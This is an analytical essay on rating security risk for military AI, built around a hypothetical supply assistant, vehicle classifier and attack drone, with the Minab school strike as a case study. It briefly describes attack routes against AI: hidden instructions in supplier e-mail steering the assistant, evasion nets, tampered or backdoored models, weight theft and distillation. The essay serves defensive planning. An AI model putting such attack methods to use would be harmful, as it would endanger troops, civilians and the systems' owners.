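On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. The strike killed 123 children, according to reports of an unreleased Pentagon review. A UN mission reported 157 deaths in all, and Iranian state media reported 182.

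O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but many people worked in parallel and may have prepared targets long before, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on the school. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely performed as programmed and that the people behind it may be unable to keep up. Maven is designed to need few people. Kahn and colleagues recount that, in earlier use, a US Army corps with twenty staff matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the 2003 Iraq war.

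The best-supported explanation for the strike is outdated intelligence. Officials had believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officers ignored repeated warnings in the target-development software to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school.

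AI's role in the strike is disputed. American forces used Maven, a system built by Palantir, in the campaign, and investigators examined whether AI was to blame. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that their review listed reliance on Maven among the contributing causes, alongside old intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a human made the final decision, which is compatible with Bloomberg's report, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. The Pentagon had still not published its findings by late November, so nobody outside can settle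 the question.

None of these accounts alleges that anyone attacked Maven or tampered with its data. Minab was a safety failure, but it is also evidence of how much security a human reviewer adds. If the reports are right, a false record passed human review even though the information needed to correct it was available. A record planted by an enemy could have passed the same way.

US Central Command, which runs the campaign, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. An automated check may help a hurried reviewer, but only if it draws on different information, because a second model that reads the same outdated database would repeat its errors. Some targeting experts have suggested comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and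 sending any mismatch to a person, which might catch a school wrongly listed as a base.

### Change of use

An approval can go out of date even if the software doesn't change. Suppose an official approves B to help analysts count vehicles. An artillery unit asks for a copy of the video and begins to aim at the boxes B draws around vehicles. At first the gunners wait for an analyst to confirm each box, but during a busy week they stop waiting.

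B's code, weights and test scores haven't changed, but it now guides fire instead of just supplying information. An engineer using MIL-STD-882E could reasonably move it from category 4 to category 2, which changes the index for a potentially fatal error from 3 to 1, a more serious level. The enemy previously wanted B to miss their trucks, but they might now attack it to make it mark a bus as a target.

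Similarly, Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to find objects in drone video, and its successor now helps commanders choose targets in a war.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that labels such as "human-in-the-loop" do not capture these shifts. A weapon may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes during a mission, and an advisory system may shape a lethal decision without carrying it out. The paper proposes extra oversight for any system that depends on machine learning, carries risks specific to machine learning, and contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force, whether or not a human is in charge. The artillery unit's use of B would meet that test, but so would C, and the test does not show which of the two needs more protection.

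Monitoring may also miss a change of use. The *Accelerated Mission Software* instruction requires continuous checks on performance, but B's accuracy would look normal throughout. The Pentagon requires a new authorisation for a changed system only if the risk has changed, and this rule depends on somebody noticing the change. An approval should therefore name who may receive the output, what they may do with it and which checks must come first. Under such an approval, the artillery unit's request would have gone back to the official before the unit fired.

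### What use alone demands of A, B and C

Leaving aside how bad the harm would be and who might attack, the three systems compare as follows:

| | A: supply assistant | B: vehicle classifier | C: attack drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Office network, with text from outsiders | Changing weather and terrain, which an enemy can alter | Battlefield, often under jamming |
| Authority | Drafts orders | Flags frames, and so decides what analysts see | Steers itself into a chosen target |
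| Time to correct | Hours or days | Minutes or hours for a false alarm; perhaps none for a missed vehicle | None once the link is lost |
| Dependence | Low while clerks can still order by hand | High if there are too few analysts to watch all the video | High whenever the enemy is jamming |
| Demand from use alone | Lowest | Intermediate, but high for missed vehicles | Highest |

C's owners cannot count on anyone being able to intervene during flight, so its protection has to be in place before launch. They need to know that the model on board is the one they tested and that the drone will do something safe if it loses the target.

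B's owners could reduce the demand by changing how the analysts work. An analyst who looked at one unflagged frame every thirty seconds would have two chances to notice a truck that stayed in view for a minute, whatever net the enemy had put over it. These checks would take some of the analysts' time, but would give them some of the independent information they now lack.

A ranks lowest only because the clerk has to submit each order. If the unit later lets A place small orders by itself, a hidden instruction in a supplier's e-mail could lead directly to a delivery. A would then need firm limits on what it can buy, from whom and for how much.

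## Consequence: grading the harm from failure

Consequence, the second factor on the British card, is the harm that follows if a system fails, leaks information or comes under an enemy's control. It is separate from intended use, which determines what an attacker could make the system do. System C, the attack drone, has the same authority over an empty desert as over a crowded market, but a failure over the market would do far more harm.

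### Six kinds of loss

A failure can kill or injure a military's own forces, for example when system B, the vehicle classifier, misses trucks carrying an ambush force. It can kill civilians, as when system C drifts onto a bystander. It can make the mission fail, as when a convoy doesn't arrive because its brakes don't work. It can also expose secrets, such as surveillance drone routes.

The other two losses, escalation and the loss of allies' trust, depend on how foreign governments react. If C crosses a border and hits a neighbour's patrol, the neighbour may mistake the malfunction for a deliberate attack and retaliate. An ally that lent its drone footage to train B may stop sharing intelligence if the footage leaks. Both losses are hard to predict, since the same accident might end with an apology when relations are calm but start a crisis when they are tense.

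### How the United States grades consequence

American agencies grade consequence with NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199. Officials rate the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability separately, each as low, moderate or high.

| Grade | Effect on the organisation's work | Damage and financial loss | Harm to people |
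|---|---|---|---|
| Low | It can do its main jobs, but noticeably less well | Minor | Minor |
| Moderate | It can do its main jobs, but significantly less well | Significant | Significant, but no deaths or life-threatening injuries |
| High | It cannot do one or more of its main jobs | Major | Deaths or life-threatening injuries |

FIPS 199 excludes national security systems, such as weapons and classified networks. *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (CNSSI 1253, 2022) extends the FIPS 199 method to them. It comes from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets security rules for such systems across the US government. DoD requires its organisations to use CNSSI 1253 for all their systems, so it covers system A, the supply assistant, as well as B and C.

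Grading starts with a list of every type of information the system handles. The owner of each type grades the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the system takes the highest grade for each. Officials write the result as three letters in that order, so M-M-H means moderate, moderate and high. An authorising official must approve the grades, and nobody may change them to justify cheaper or stricter protection. A commander who cannot afford to protect a high-grade system has to make that case openly when choosing the controls.

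The future of CNSSI 1253 is uncertain. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) rescinded the 1990 directive that gave it its authority. The memorandum also ordered the committee to review all its instructions and withdraw or harmonise them where needed, a process due to end in December 2026. NIST's standards apply as a minimum unless the committee decides otherwise, so the three grades will probably survive in some form. The Pentagon has also replaced the wider risk-management process that included the grading, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*.

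### Grading A, B and C

A handles parts catalogues, supplier e-mails, past orders and new drafts. The catalogues are public, so confidentiality does not apply to them. A single order for brakes would rate low because it reveals little. But thousands of orders together could show which units are preparing to move, and NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2008) allows officials to raise a grade when information becomes more sensitive in bulk. A therefore rates moderate for confidentiality.

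For integrity, the worst plausible result is a run of false orders that keeps a workshop's vehicles off the road for weeks, so the grade is also moderate. The clerk's check does not lower this grade, because NIST advises officials to judge the harm independently of whatever is in place to limit it. They can count human review only later, when they decide how much protection A needs. The grade for availability is low, because the supply unit can still do its job with clerks ordering by hand.

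| | A: supply assistant | B: vehicle classifier | C: attack drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Moderate: orders in bulk reveal preparations | Moderate: stolen footage shows where drones fly, and a stolen model helps an enemy practise evasion | Moderate: a captured drone gives the enemy the tracking model to study |
| Integrity | Moderate: false orders keep vehicles off the road | High: a hidden column could kill troops | High: a diverted drone could kill bystanders or its own side |
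| Availability | Low: clerks can order by hand | Moderate: analysts can watch the video themselves, but cover much less of it | High: troops may have no other way to stop an assault |
| Result | M-M-L | M-H-M | M-H-H |

The moderate confidentiality grades for B and C are debatable. NIST tells officials to consider whether an attacker could use stolen information to take control of something else. If a stolen model let an enemy reliably hide trucks or divert drones, the theft would lead to deaths and the grade should be high. A moderate grade is reasonable only while it is doubtful that such attacks would work in the field.

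C's grades match those of a FIPS 199 example, a power-control system at a large military base. Managers rated that system's integrity and availability high because false sensor data or an outage could cut the base's electricity. The match also shows how coarse the scale is at the top. "High" is the highest grade and begins at a single death, so one fatal accident and the loss of a war receive the same grade.

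Another weakness is that the method grades the information in a system rather than what the system does. NIST did this "in the interest of simplification", assuming that the information is a good enough guide to the worst case. C carries little information beyond a camera feed, so someone who graded only the feed might rate it low. The table avoids this by also counting C's target choice and steering commands as information. DoD's guidance similarly bases the grades on the system's mission as well as its data.

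### Which losses the guides count

The European Defence Agency's risk analysis lists the "damage" from each risk it covers, mostly in technical terms. For an evasion attack, the damage is that the system misclassifies its input and people find it hard to understand why. The analysis does not grade the damage, so missing a lorry would count the same as missing a missile.

DoD's voluntary *Defense AI Guide on Risk* (DAGR) sorts risks into social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability factors. The political factors include international relations, and the operational factors include reputation, law and ethics.

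| Loss | FIPS 199 and CNSSI 1253 | European Defence Agency | DAGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own forces | Yes, as harm to individuals | In general terms, as harm to humans | Implied by operational factors |
| Civilians | Yes, as harm to individuals | In general terms, as harm to humans | Yes, as human security |
| Mission | Yes | As poor technical performance | Yes |
| Secrets | Yes | Yes, especially where data sits in one place | Implied, as compromised technology |
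| Escalation | Not named | No | Implied by international relations |
| Allies' trust | Not named | No | Implied by international relations and reputation |

FIPS 199 does tell officials to consider "the overall national interest", so they can count escalation and loss of trust as harms. They can also count these harms indirectly. If an ally would stop sharing footage after a leak, and B could not work without that footage, the force would lose a capability, and B would be rated high for confidentiality.

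DAGR is broader, but its arithmetic is crude. Assessors score each risk by its likelihood and severity, choose ways to reduce the risks, score them again and add up the scores within each factor. An extreme event scores 12 if it is likely and 4 if it is very unlikely, so four trivial risks that score 1 each count as much as one very unlikely extreme event.

### One flaw in a thousand drones

Conventional weapons mostly fail one at a time, but a thousand copies of C may all carry the same tracking model and therefore the same flaws.

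Suppose each of 1,000 drones has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, independently of the others. The expected number of failures that day is 10, and the chance of more than 25 is below one in 10,000.

Now suppose the drones never fail individually, but each day there is a 1% chance that the enemy exploits a flaw in their shared model and disables all 1,000. The expected number of failures per day is still 10, but on any given day the force loses either no drones or all of them.

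A third option is to give 500 drones one model and 500 another, each with its own independent 1% chance of exploitation:

| | Independent failures | One shared model | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of losing at least 500 drones | Practically zero | 1% | About 2% |
| Chance of losing all 1,000 | Practically zero | 1% | 0.01% |

Whether the second model helps depends on how many drones the mission needs. If 400 are enough, two models cut the chance of failure from 1% to 0.01%. If the mission needs 600, two models double the chance of failure, because losing either half leaves the force short. Two models also cost more to build and test, and they may share a flaw if both were trained on the same data.

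If every drone is valued at the same fixed price, the Gordon-Loeb formula would give the same recommended spending in all three cases. But a force that loses ten drones can still fly the other 990, while a force that loses all of them may also lose its position.

The example is extreme in one way, because a patterned net protects only the vehicle under it and an enemy would need many nets to defeat many drones. A tampered software update is closer to the shared case, since it could reach the whole fleet overnight. But the example is also too mild, because it treats the day of the failure as random. The European Defence Agency warns that an enemy who has extracted a model may be able to choose when to degrade its performance. The enemy would probably save the attack for the day of the main assault.

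Officials should therefore grade the fleet as a whole. C's high grade for availability assumes that many drones stop at once. Anyone who graded a single drone would probably rate its loss low, and repeating that judgement for 1,000 drones would not reveal the danger of many stopping together. NIST's guide has no rule for copies of a model, but it lets owners raise a system's level because of the "sheer number" of other systems that rely on it. That provision fits if owners treat the model as the system and the drones as the other systems.

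### Wrong outputs that look normal

If B crashes, the analysts notice within a minute and start watching the video themselves, but they may not notice for weeks if it ignores every vehicle with a certain mark on its roof. NIST warns that an undetected loss of integrity can be catastrophic for many types of information. However, the three grades do not reflect how long an error is likely to go unnoticed.

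The time it takes to detect errors can matter more than the size of each one. Suppose A handles 100 orders a day and an attacker diverts one in fifty. If the clerks find out the same afternoon, they have two orders to correct. If they find out after thirty working days, they have sixty, and some of the parts will be gone. An AI system's confidence score may not help them find out sooner, since a model can give a wrong answer a high score.

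An output that is harmless where it is produced can also become dangerous when somebody uses it elsewhere. Suppose planners begin to use A's monthly summary of brake orders to judge which armoured vehicles are fit to fight. An error that once delayed a delivery could now send a company into battle with vehicles that cannot stop. NIST gives the example of weather information, which is not sensitive in itself but becomes critical when air traffic controllers rely on it. DoD recommends that owners review their AI systems' outputs, at least whenever a system comes up for re-authorisation, and consider whether the grades still fit, but new people can start using a summary long before then.

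NIST and DAGR handle such links in opposite ways. Suppose C's operator relies on B's boxes to choose targets. Under NIST's approach, B's grade should reflect the harm that C could do. DAGR instead adds part of B's risk to C's. If B scores 6 on operational factors, C scores 8 and the assessors put the strength of the dependency at 50%, C's score rises to 11 and B's stays at 6. The higher score gives C's commander reason to be careful, but B's owners get no reason to improve B, even though that may be the cheapest way to prevent the harm.

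### A minor system with a path to a critical one

Suppose A shares a network with a database that depots use to look up which ammunition to send to which unit. A is a modest target on its own, but an attacker who took over its account might then alter the database and leave an artillery battery without shells.

The case for grading A by the harm a breach of the database could cause is that attackers look for the easiest way in. If the database is well protected and A is not, they will start with A. NIST therefore tells officials to consider every system that an intruder could reach through the one they are grading. DAGR would miss this path because it counts a link only when one AI system depends on another to work, and the database does not depend on A.

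The objection to grading a system by the most critical one it connects to is that almost everything on a network connects, directly or indirectly, to something critical. The systems would all be graded high, and the grades would no longer help anyone decide what to protect first. Route Fifty's *When systems are connected, can any be called low impact?* raised this problem in 2009, when barriers between systems were already becoming porous.

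A's integrity requirement should depend on how much the connection lets an intruder do. If A's account can write to the ammunition database, an attacker who controls A can change the database without breaking into anything else, so A's integrity should be high. If the attacker would still have to break through a separate, well-defended login, most of the protection belongs at that login. The owners may also be able to remove the connection. A does not need permission to write to the database to draft orders for brakes, and taking that permission away would probably cost less than protecting all of A to a high standard.

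Some paths involve no network. A classroom simulator that contains a copy of C's tracking model harms nobody if it breaks, but a thief who takes it can practise attacks on the same model that the drones use. Grading by information works well here because the model keeps its grade wherever somebody copies it. The simulator should therefore have a confidentiality grade of at least moderate.

### When switching off does the harm

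Security staff often respond to a suspected attack by taking the system offline. That is sensible for A but could be deadly for troops who rely on C. Even routine maintenance can be dangerous. DoD's *Control Systems SRG*, a security guide for systems that run physical equipment, describes a software upgrade that rebooted a computer and kept an alarm from going off, so a fire burned for three and a half hours before anyone discovered it.

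Suppose a unit depends on C to hold a village, and engineers learn that somebody may have tampered with the tracking model. They estimate a 5% chance that the enemy will exploit the flaw that night, which would kill about 20 people. If they ground the drones, they estimate a 30% chance that the enemy will break through and kill about 10 people. The expected loss is one life if the drones fly and three if they do not. On these figures, the unit should keep flying the drones unless the chance of exploitation exceeds 15%.

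The calculation leaves out who would die. Grounding the drones puts the soldiers at risk, while flying them may endanger villagers who have not agreed to take that risk for the soldiers' sake. A commander might reasonably accept more danger to the unit to protect the villagers. There may also be options in between, such as flying only over open ground or repairing half the drones at a time.

A rule of always grounding suspect systems would create a new weakness, because an enemy who knew the rule could ground the whole drone fleet just by spreading a convincing rumour of a backdoor.

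If somebody may have tampered with C, its high integrity grade is a reason to stop it, but its high availability grade is a reason to keep it running. A single overall grade of "high" would hide this conflict. Since the conflict is foreseeable, C's owners should prepare for it before deployment, for example by keeping an older, trusted version of the model ready to load.

The harm from a shutdown also depends on how long it lasts and on what people can still do without the system. The European Defence Agency recommends continuous training both with and without AI. If B's analysts stop practising their work without B, its availability grade should rise from moderate to high, even though nothing about B has changed. Regular exercises with B switched off would keep the grade at moderate.

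### Very small chances of catastrophe

A force may have to decide whether a one-in-a-million chance of disaster should determine how well it protects a system. Neither American method settles this. FIPS 199 grades the harm that could be expected from a loss and leaves the chance of an attack to a later assessment. DAGR includes likelihood, but its lowest band runs from 0 to about 20%, so a catastrophe scores 4 whether its chance is one in a million or one in ten. Yet if a military had 1,000 independent systems, each with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be about 0.1%. If the chance per system were one in 1,000, it would be about 63%.

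Those who would base the level on the small chance argue that a country cannot recover from some losses, and that averages are of little use to a state that gets only one chance to avoid a nuclear war. They also distrust the estimates. Suppose a fleet of C drones operates near the border of a nuclear-armed neighbour. Planners put the chance that an enemy exploits the shared model at 1%, the chance that drones then cross the border at 10%, the chance that the neighbour takes this for an attack at 10%, and the chance that it starts a major war at 1%. The combined chance is one in a million. If each estimate is ten times too low, the true figure is one in 100.

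Those who disagree can use the same calculation. If each estimate is ten times too high, the chance is one in ten billion, and money spent reducing it would have saved more lives elsewhere. Caution can also lead to catastrophe. If securing C against a remote danger takes a year, troops go without it for that year, which might contribute to losing a war.

The second group is right that a tiny probability should not automatically put a whole system at the highest level, and the first group is right that nobody should dismiss an irrecoverable loss based on a guess. Breaking any one link in the chain of events prevents the disaster, which offers a way to act on both points. C's owners could fit an independent device that brings a drone down before it reaches the border and that an attacker cannot reach through the tracking model. If it stopped 99 crossings out of 100, it would cut the risk a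 hundredfold, whether the original risk was one in a million or one in 100. The device would need very strong protection, but the rest of C could keep the level that its more likely failures justify.

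## The adversary environment: who may attack, and with what

The third factor on the British card is how hostile a system's surroundings are. It is more exactly called the adversary environment, meaning who may attack the system where it is used, and with what skill, access and motive. Few adversaries would want to attack a copy of system B, the vehicle classifier, that counts lorries on a training range at home, but a foreign army would want an identical copy to fail if it were watching a disputed border.

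### How war changes the attacker

Capability covers the attackers' skills, tools, people and money. Access is what they can reach, such as a clerk's inbox, a supplier's factory or a drone. Motive is what they stand to gain, and opportunity is a moment when an attack is possible and worthwhile. A deliberate attack needs all four, so an owner can stop it by removing any one. For example, B's ground station is safe from deliberate attack by a brilliant hacker who has no route into it, or by a technician who has a key but no reason to cause damage.

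| | Peacetime | Crisis | Battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Specialists with years to work | The same specialists, working to a deadline | Specialists, plus troops with jammers, nets and guns |
| Access | Networks, suppliers, recruited staff | Also hurried updates and new users | Also the ground in front of the camera, and captured hardware |
| Motive | Steal and study without anyone noticing | Get an attack ready and hold it back | Make the system fail now, even if the defender notices |
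| Opportunity | Plentiful, but early discovery gives the defender time to repair | Limited, because discovery could start the war | Brief moments when a failure decides something |

The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a report to the US Secretary of Defense, lists corrupted data, tampered supplies, traitorous insiders and physical attack among the threats to expect in a full-scale war with an equal opponent. An enemy who found a weakness in B would have good reason to save it for such a war, so several years without incident reveal little about how B would fare in the first week.

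Capture changes an attacker's access more than anything else. In peacetime, a spy who wants the tracking model from system C, the attack drone, has to get into a guarded server, but in battle an infantryman can pick up a crashed drone in a field. C's owners can encrypt the model, but the drone has to keep working after jamming cuts its link, so it has to carry the key. Special hardware can make the key hard to extract, but buyers cannot assume it will. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI laboratories, notes that commercial AI chips come with threat models that exclude physical attacks.

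The owners should assume that the enemy will capture some drones, and ask how long a captured model stays useful. If enemy engineers need six weeks to develop a method of evasion from a wreck, and the owners replace the model every four weeks, the method will arrive too late unless the new model has the same flaws as the old one.

### The Defense Science Board's six tiers

A threat tier is a grade on a scale of attacker capability. The Defense Science Board defined six:

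| Tier | What the attackers can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Use malicious code that others wrote | An infected e-mail from a stranger |
| II | Build their own tools to exploit publicly known weaknesses | An infected e-mail that seems to come from a colleague |
| III | Find and use weaknesses nobody has published | Stealing executives' data to sell to other criminals |
| IV | Do the same with large, well-funded teams, criminal or state | Flame, a highly complex computer virus |
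| V | Create new weaknesses by tampering with products before delivery | Altered chips |
| VI | Combine hacking with spies and military force, in many operations at once | Bribing or blackmailing staff to get into a closed system |

In an early case of high-tier tampering, Soviet intelligence began in the late 1970s to bug electric typewriters in American diplomatic buildings in Moscow and Leningrad, 16 in all. The bugs transmitted every keystroke. The United States learned of them only through a tip from another country's intelligence service.

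The board believed that well-run defences could stop attackers in tiers I and II. A military would also need plans to limit the damage from attackers in tiers III and IV. It could not fully defend itself against tiers V and VI and would have to rely partly on deterrence. The board considered protecting every military system against the most advanced threats "neither feasible nor affordable".

A defender cannot infer an attacker's tier from the tier of the attack. The board points out that capable states use the simplest method that will work, partly to hide among ordinary criminals and partly to avoid exposing their best techniques. They may also lend those techniques to proxies. An infected e-mail to the clerks who use system A, the supply assistant, could come from a teenager or an intelligence service.

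### RAND's capacity classes and security levels

The American research organisation RAND (2024) built a second scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*. It has five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level should withstand the class with the same number and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Class | Roughly comparable to | Typical attackers | Some measures at the matching level |
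|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1: multi-factor login, access controls |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2: weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| OC3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees | SL3: tightly controlled access, two independent layers of security |
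| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, state support | Many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4: isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| OC5 | 1,000 experts years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities | SL5: a completely isolated network, eight layers |

RAND classifies operations, while the board classifies attackers. The difference matters because even the strongest states have limited resources. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. B's owners therefore need to consider whether a major state would use one of its few OC5 operations on B, as well as whether it could.

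The levels deal only with the theft of weights, and only for the most advanced commercial models. They leave out poisoning, jamming and nets over trucks. They also depend on the owner being able to lock the weights away. Under SL2, organisations store weights on servers rather than local devices, which C cannot do because every drone carries a copy.

Other researchers have extended the scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the know-how behind a model, and suggests that an organisation might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for know-how. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes adding protection against backdoors, with the top level meant to withstand the most capable states.

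### Attempts to reach the highest level

In 2024 RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". The experts it consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3's measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

A non-profit task force founded in March 2025 wants AI laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Its first draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Model weights would be kept in enclaves inside a network with no outside connections, and the link out of each enclave would carry very little data. At one megabit per second, for example, a thief would need about six months to copy a two-terabyte model. The draft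 leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can reliably detect hostile material in training data.

Government standards are at an earlier stage. In July 2026, NIST published Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft analysis of threats and security gaps in AI data centres. The top level in Section 1513 could eventually require the Pentagon's suppliers to have strong protection.

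In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. His statement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), attributes the delay to a higher standard and not to any incident. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if progress falls short by January.

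All this work would help the vendor of A's language model much more than it would help C's owners. If C's compact tracker took up 50 megabytes, it would pass through the same one-megabit link in less than seven minutes.

### Attackers choose the weakest route

A power company can estimate how often lightning will strike a mast from past strikes, but past attacks are a less reliable guide to future ones because attackers study the defenses and adapt. A determined opponent who finds one route blocked will try another, so the chance of an attack by each route depends on how well the owners have defended all the others.

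For B, the Gordon-Loeb formula gave a recommended spend of £532,000, which cut the chance of a successful attack from 40% to about 6%. That calculation assumed there was only one route of attack. Suppose instead that the money protects only B's network, and that an enemy could also bribe a technician at the contractor that maintains the software, with a 35% chance of success. The enemy watches the defences and picks whichever route is more likely to succeed. A successful attack still costs £10 million.

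| Spending | Success by network | Success by bribery | Enemy's best chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 40% | 35% | 40% | £4 million |
| £532,000 on the network | 6% | 35% | 35% | £3.5 million |
| £290,000 on the network, £242,000 on the contractor | 10% | 10% | 10% | £1 million |

Protecting the network alone costs £532,000 and prevents only £500,000 of loss, so it is not worth the money. Spreading the same sum over both routes prevents about £3 million of loss. The last row assumes spending works equally well on both routes, which is optimistic because people can be harder to secure than computers.

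The result is less stark if the enemy can try both routes independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is 61% with no extra spending, 39% with a stronger network and 19% with the money split. Strengthening the network also helps against attackers who cannot reach the technician, such as a hobbyist abroad, who may give up. An intelligence service would send someone to bribe the technician instead.

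RAND reached the same conclusion without a formula. It listed 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories, and warned that extra investment against one category does not make up for gaps in another. For example, an attacker who finds a forgotten second copy on a less secure machine can bypass the defenses around the first.

Attackers can also copy a model through its answers, without breaking into the server that holds it. In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies warned that Chinese companies were doing this to American models on a large scale (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). The agencies call this form of model extraction "distillation". Securing the weights does not prevent it as long as customers can ask the model questions.

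### Chinese and Russian interest

China and Russia have the means to attack military AI. The Defense Science Board named them, along with the United States, among the few countries capable of tier V and VI operations. SIGNAL's *Chasing a Moving Cyber Target* reports that the most dangerous organisation in these tiers is Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, followed by Russia's military intelligence directorate, the GRU, and then by China. The Pentagon asks designers of new weapons to select the threat tier they expect to face.

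There is also evidence of interest in how to tamper with hardware. The board cites a 2010 conference paper by computer scientists in Zhengzhou, China, on making covert changes to chips. They had studied the method, but the paper does not set out a plan to use it, and open research of this kind can also help defenders.

Chinese interest in American AI is better documented. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the September warning concerned six firms copying the commercial models Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Moon's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot were among the firms. Anthropic, which sells Claude, quotes a broader claim by Vice President Vance that authoritarian regimes have "stolen and used AI" to strengthen their armed forces and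 surveillance. But both the warning and Vance's claim are about acquiring AI, not sabotaging someone else's.

The evidence is strong for general cyber capability and fairly strong for Chinese copying of commercial models. It does not establish that either state plans to poison, evade or hijack military AI. Planners can still reasonably expect such attacks, because any army that B watches has an obvious motive to hide its trucks, and a state would keep its methods secret. They should record this expectation as an assumption, so that they can revise it when intelligence arrives.

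### How AI has changed attackers' means

AI has made some attacks much easier. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei writes that AI models could barely program four years earlier and now write most of the software at the leading AI firms. He also warns, as quoted in Free Press Journal, that the most advanced models pose "very real risks" to cybersecurity, including possible disruption of critical infrastructure and national security. His example is Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview.

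The Pentagon shares the concern. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, called such models "cyber weapons", according to *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026). An executive order that week set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity.

These changes blur the lines between levels in both scales of attacker. The Defense Science Board separated tier II from tier III by the ability to find unpublished weaknesses, and an attacker can now get help with that from a model. RAND's classes are defined by people, time and money, and AI can reduce the need for all three. One professional whose AI agents do the work of nine colleagues is close to running an OC3 operation. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who was lead author of RAND's 2024 report, likewise expects AI to strengthen attackers with few resources.

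AI helps attackers less with access. It cannot recover a crashed drone, and it does not give a newcomer the access to foreign telephone networks that a state has built up over decades. The gap between a hobbyist and a criminal gang has therefore probably narrowed more than the gap between a gang and a major state, especially since states have the same models or better ones.

Defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own software, but they benefit only once they install the fix. A's vendor might install it overnight. C's owners may have to recall drones from the front, and in the meantime an enemy with a similar model could find the same flaw.

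AI tools can give attackers access to information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal assistants with broad access may reveal information to people who are not authorized to see it. A clerk who cannot open another unit's order history might get a summary of it by asking the assistant.

RAND cautioned in 2024 that its estimates of which attacks were feasible could change substantially, so an official who assessed a system's potential attackers that year should assess them again.

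### The most capable opponent or the most likely one

Planners disagree about which attacker should determine the level of protection. Those who plan for the most capable opponent note that armed forces buy weapons to fight such opponents, and that the record of known attacks is misleading. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Price is also a poor guide to the threat, because an exploit for a popular web browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has one can use it again for very little.

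Thiergart and colleagues also argue that strong protection for data centres takes years to build, because nobody can add secure buildings and chips at short notice. The same is true of C, whose owners cannot replace the processors in 1,000 drones once a war has started.

The first argument for planning around the most likely opponent is that militaries have done badly against simple attacks. The Defense Science Board reported that small teams of American testers, using tools downloaded from the internet, disrupted exercises so severely that the organisers typically had to start again without the cyber attack. A military that cannot stop such attacks gains little from preparing for altered chips. Good basic security also hinders strong states, because they try simple methods first. Stronger measures slow daily work, and experts disagree on whether they would stop an OC5 operation.

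The two positions are easier to reconcile if planners separate the protections they can add later from those they cannot. C's designers should choose its processor with an attack by a major state in mind, because they cannot change it later. A's owners can begin with good basic security and tighten it in a crisis, for example by blocking e-mails from new suppliers. For both systems, the "most likely" attacker should mean the one most likely to attack when the system matters most, not on an average day.

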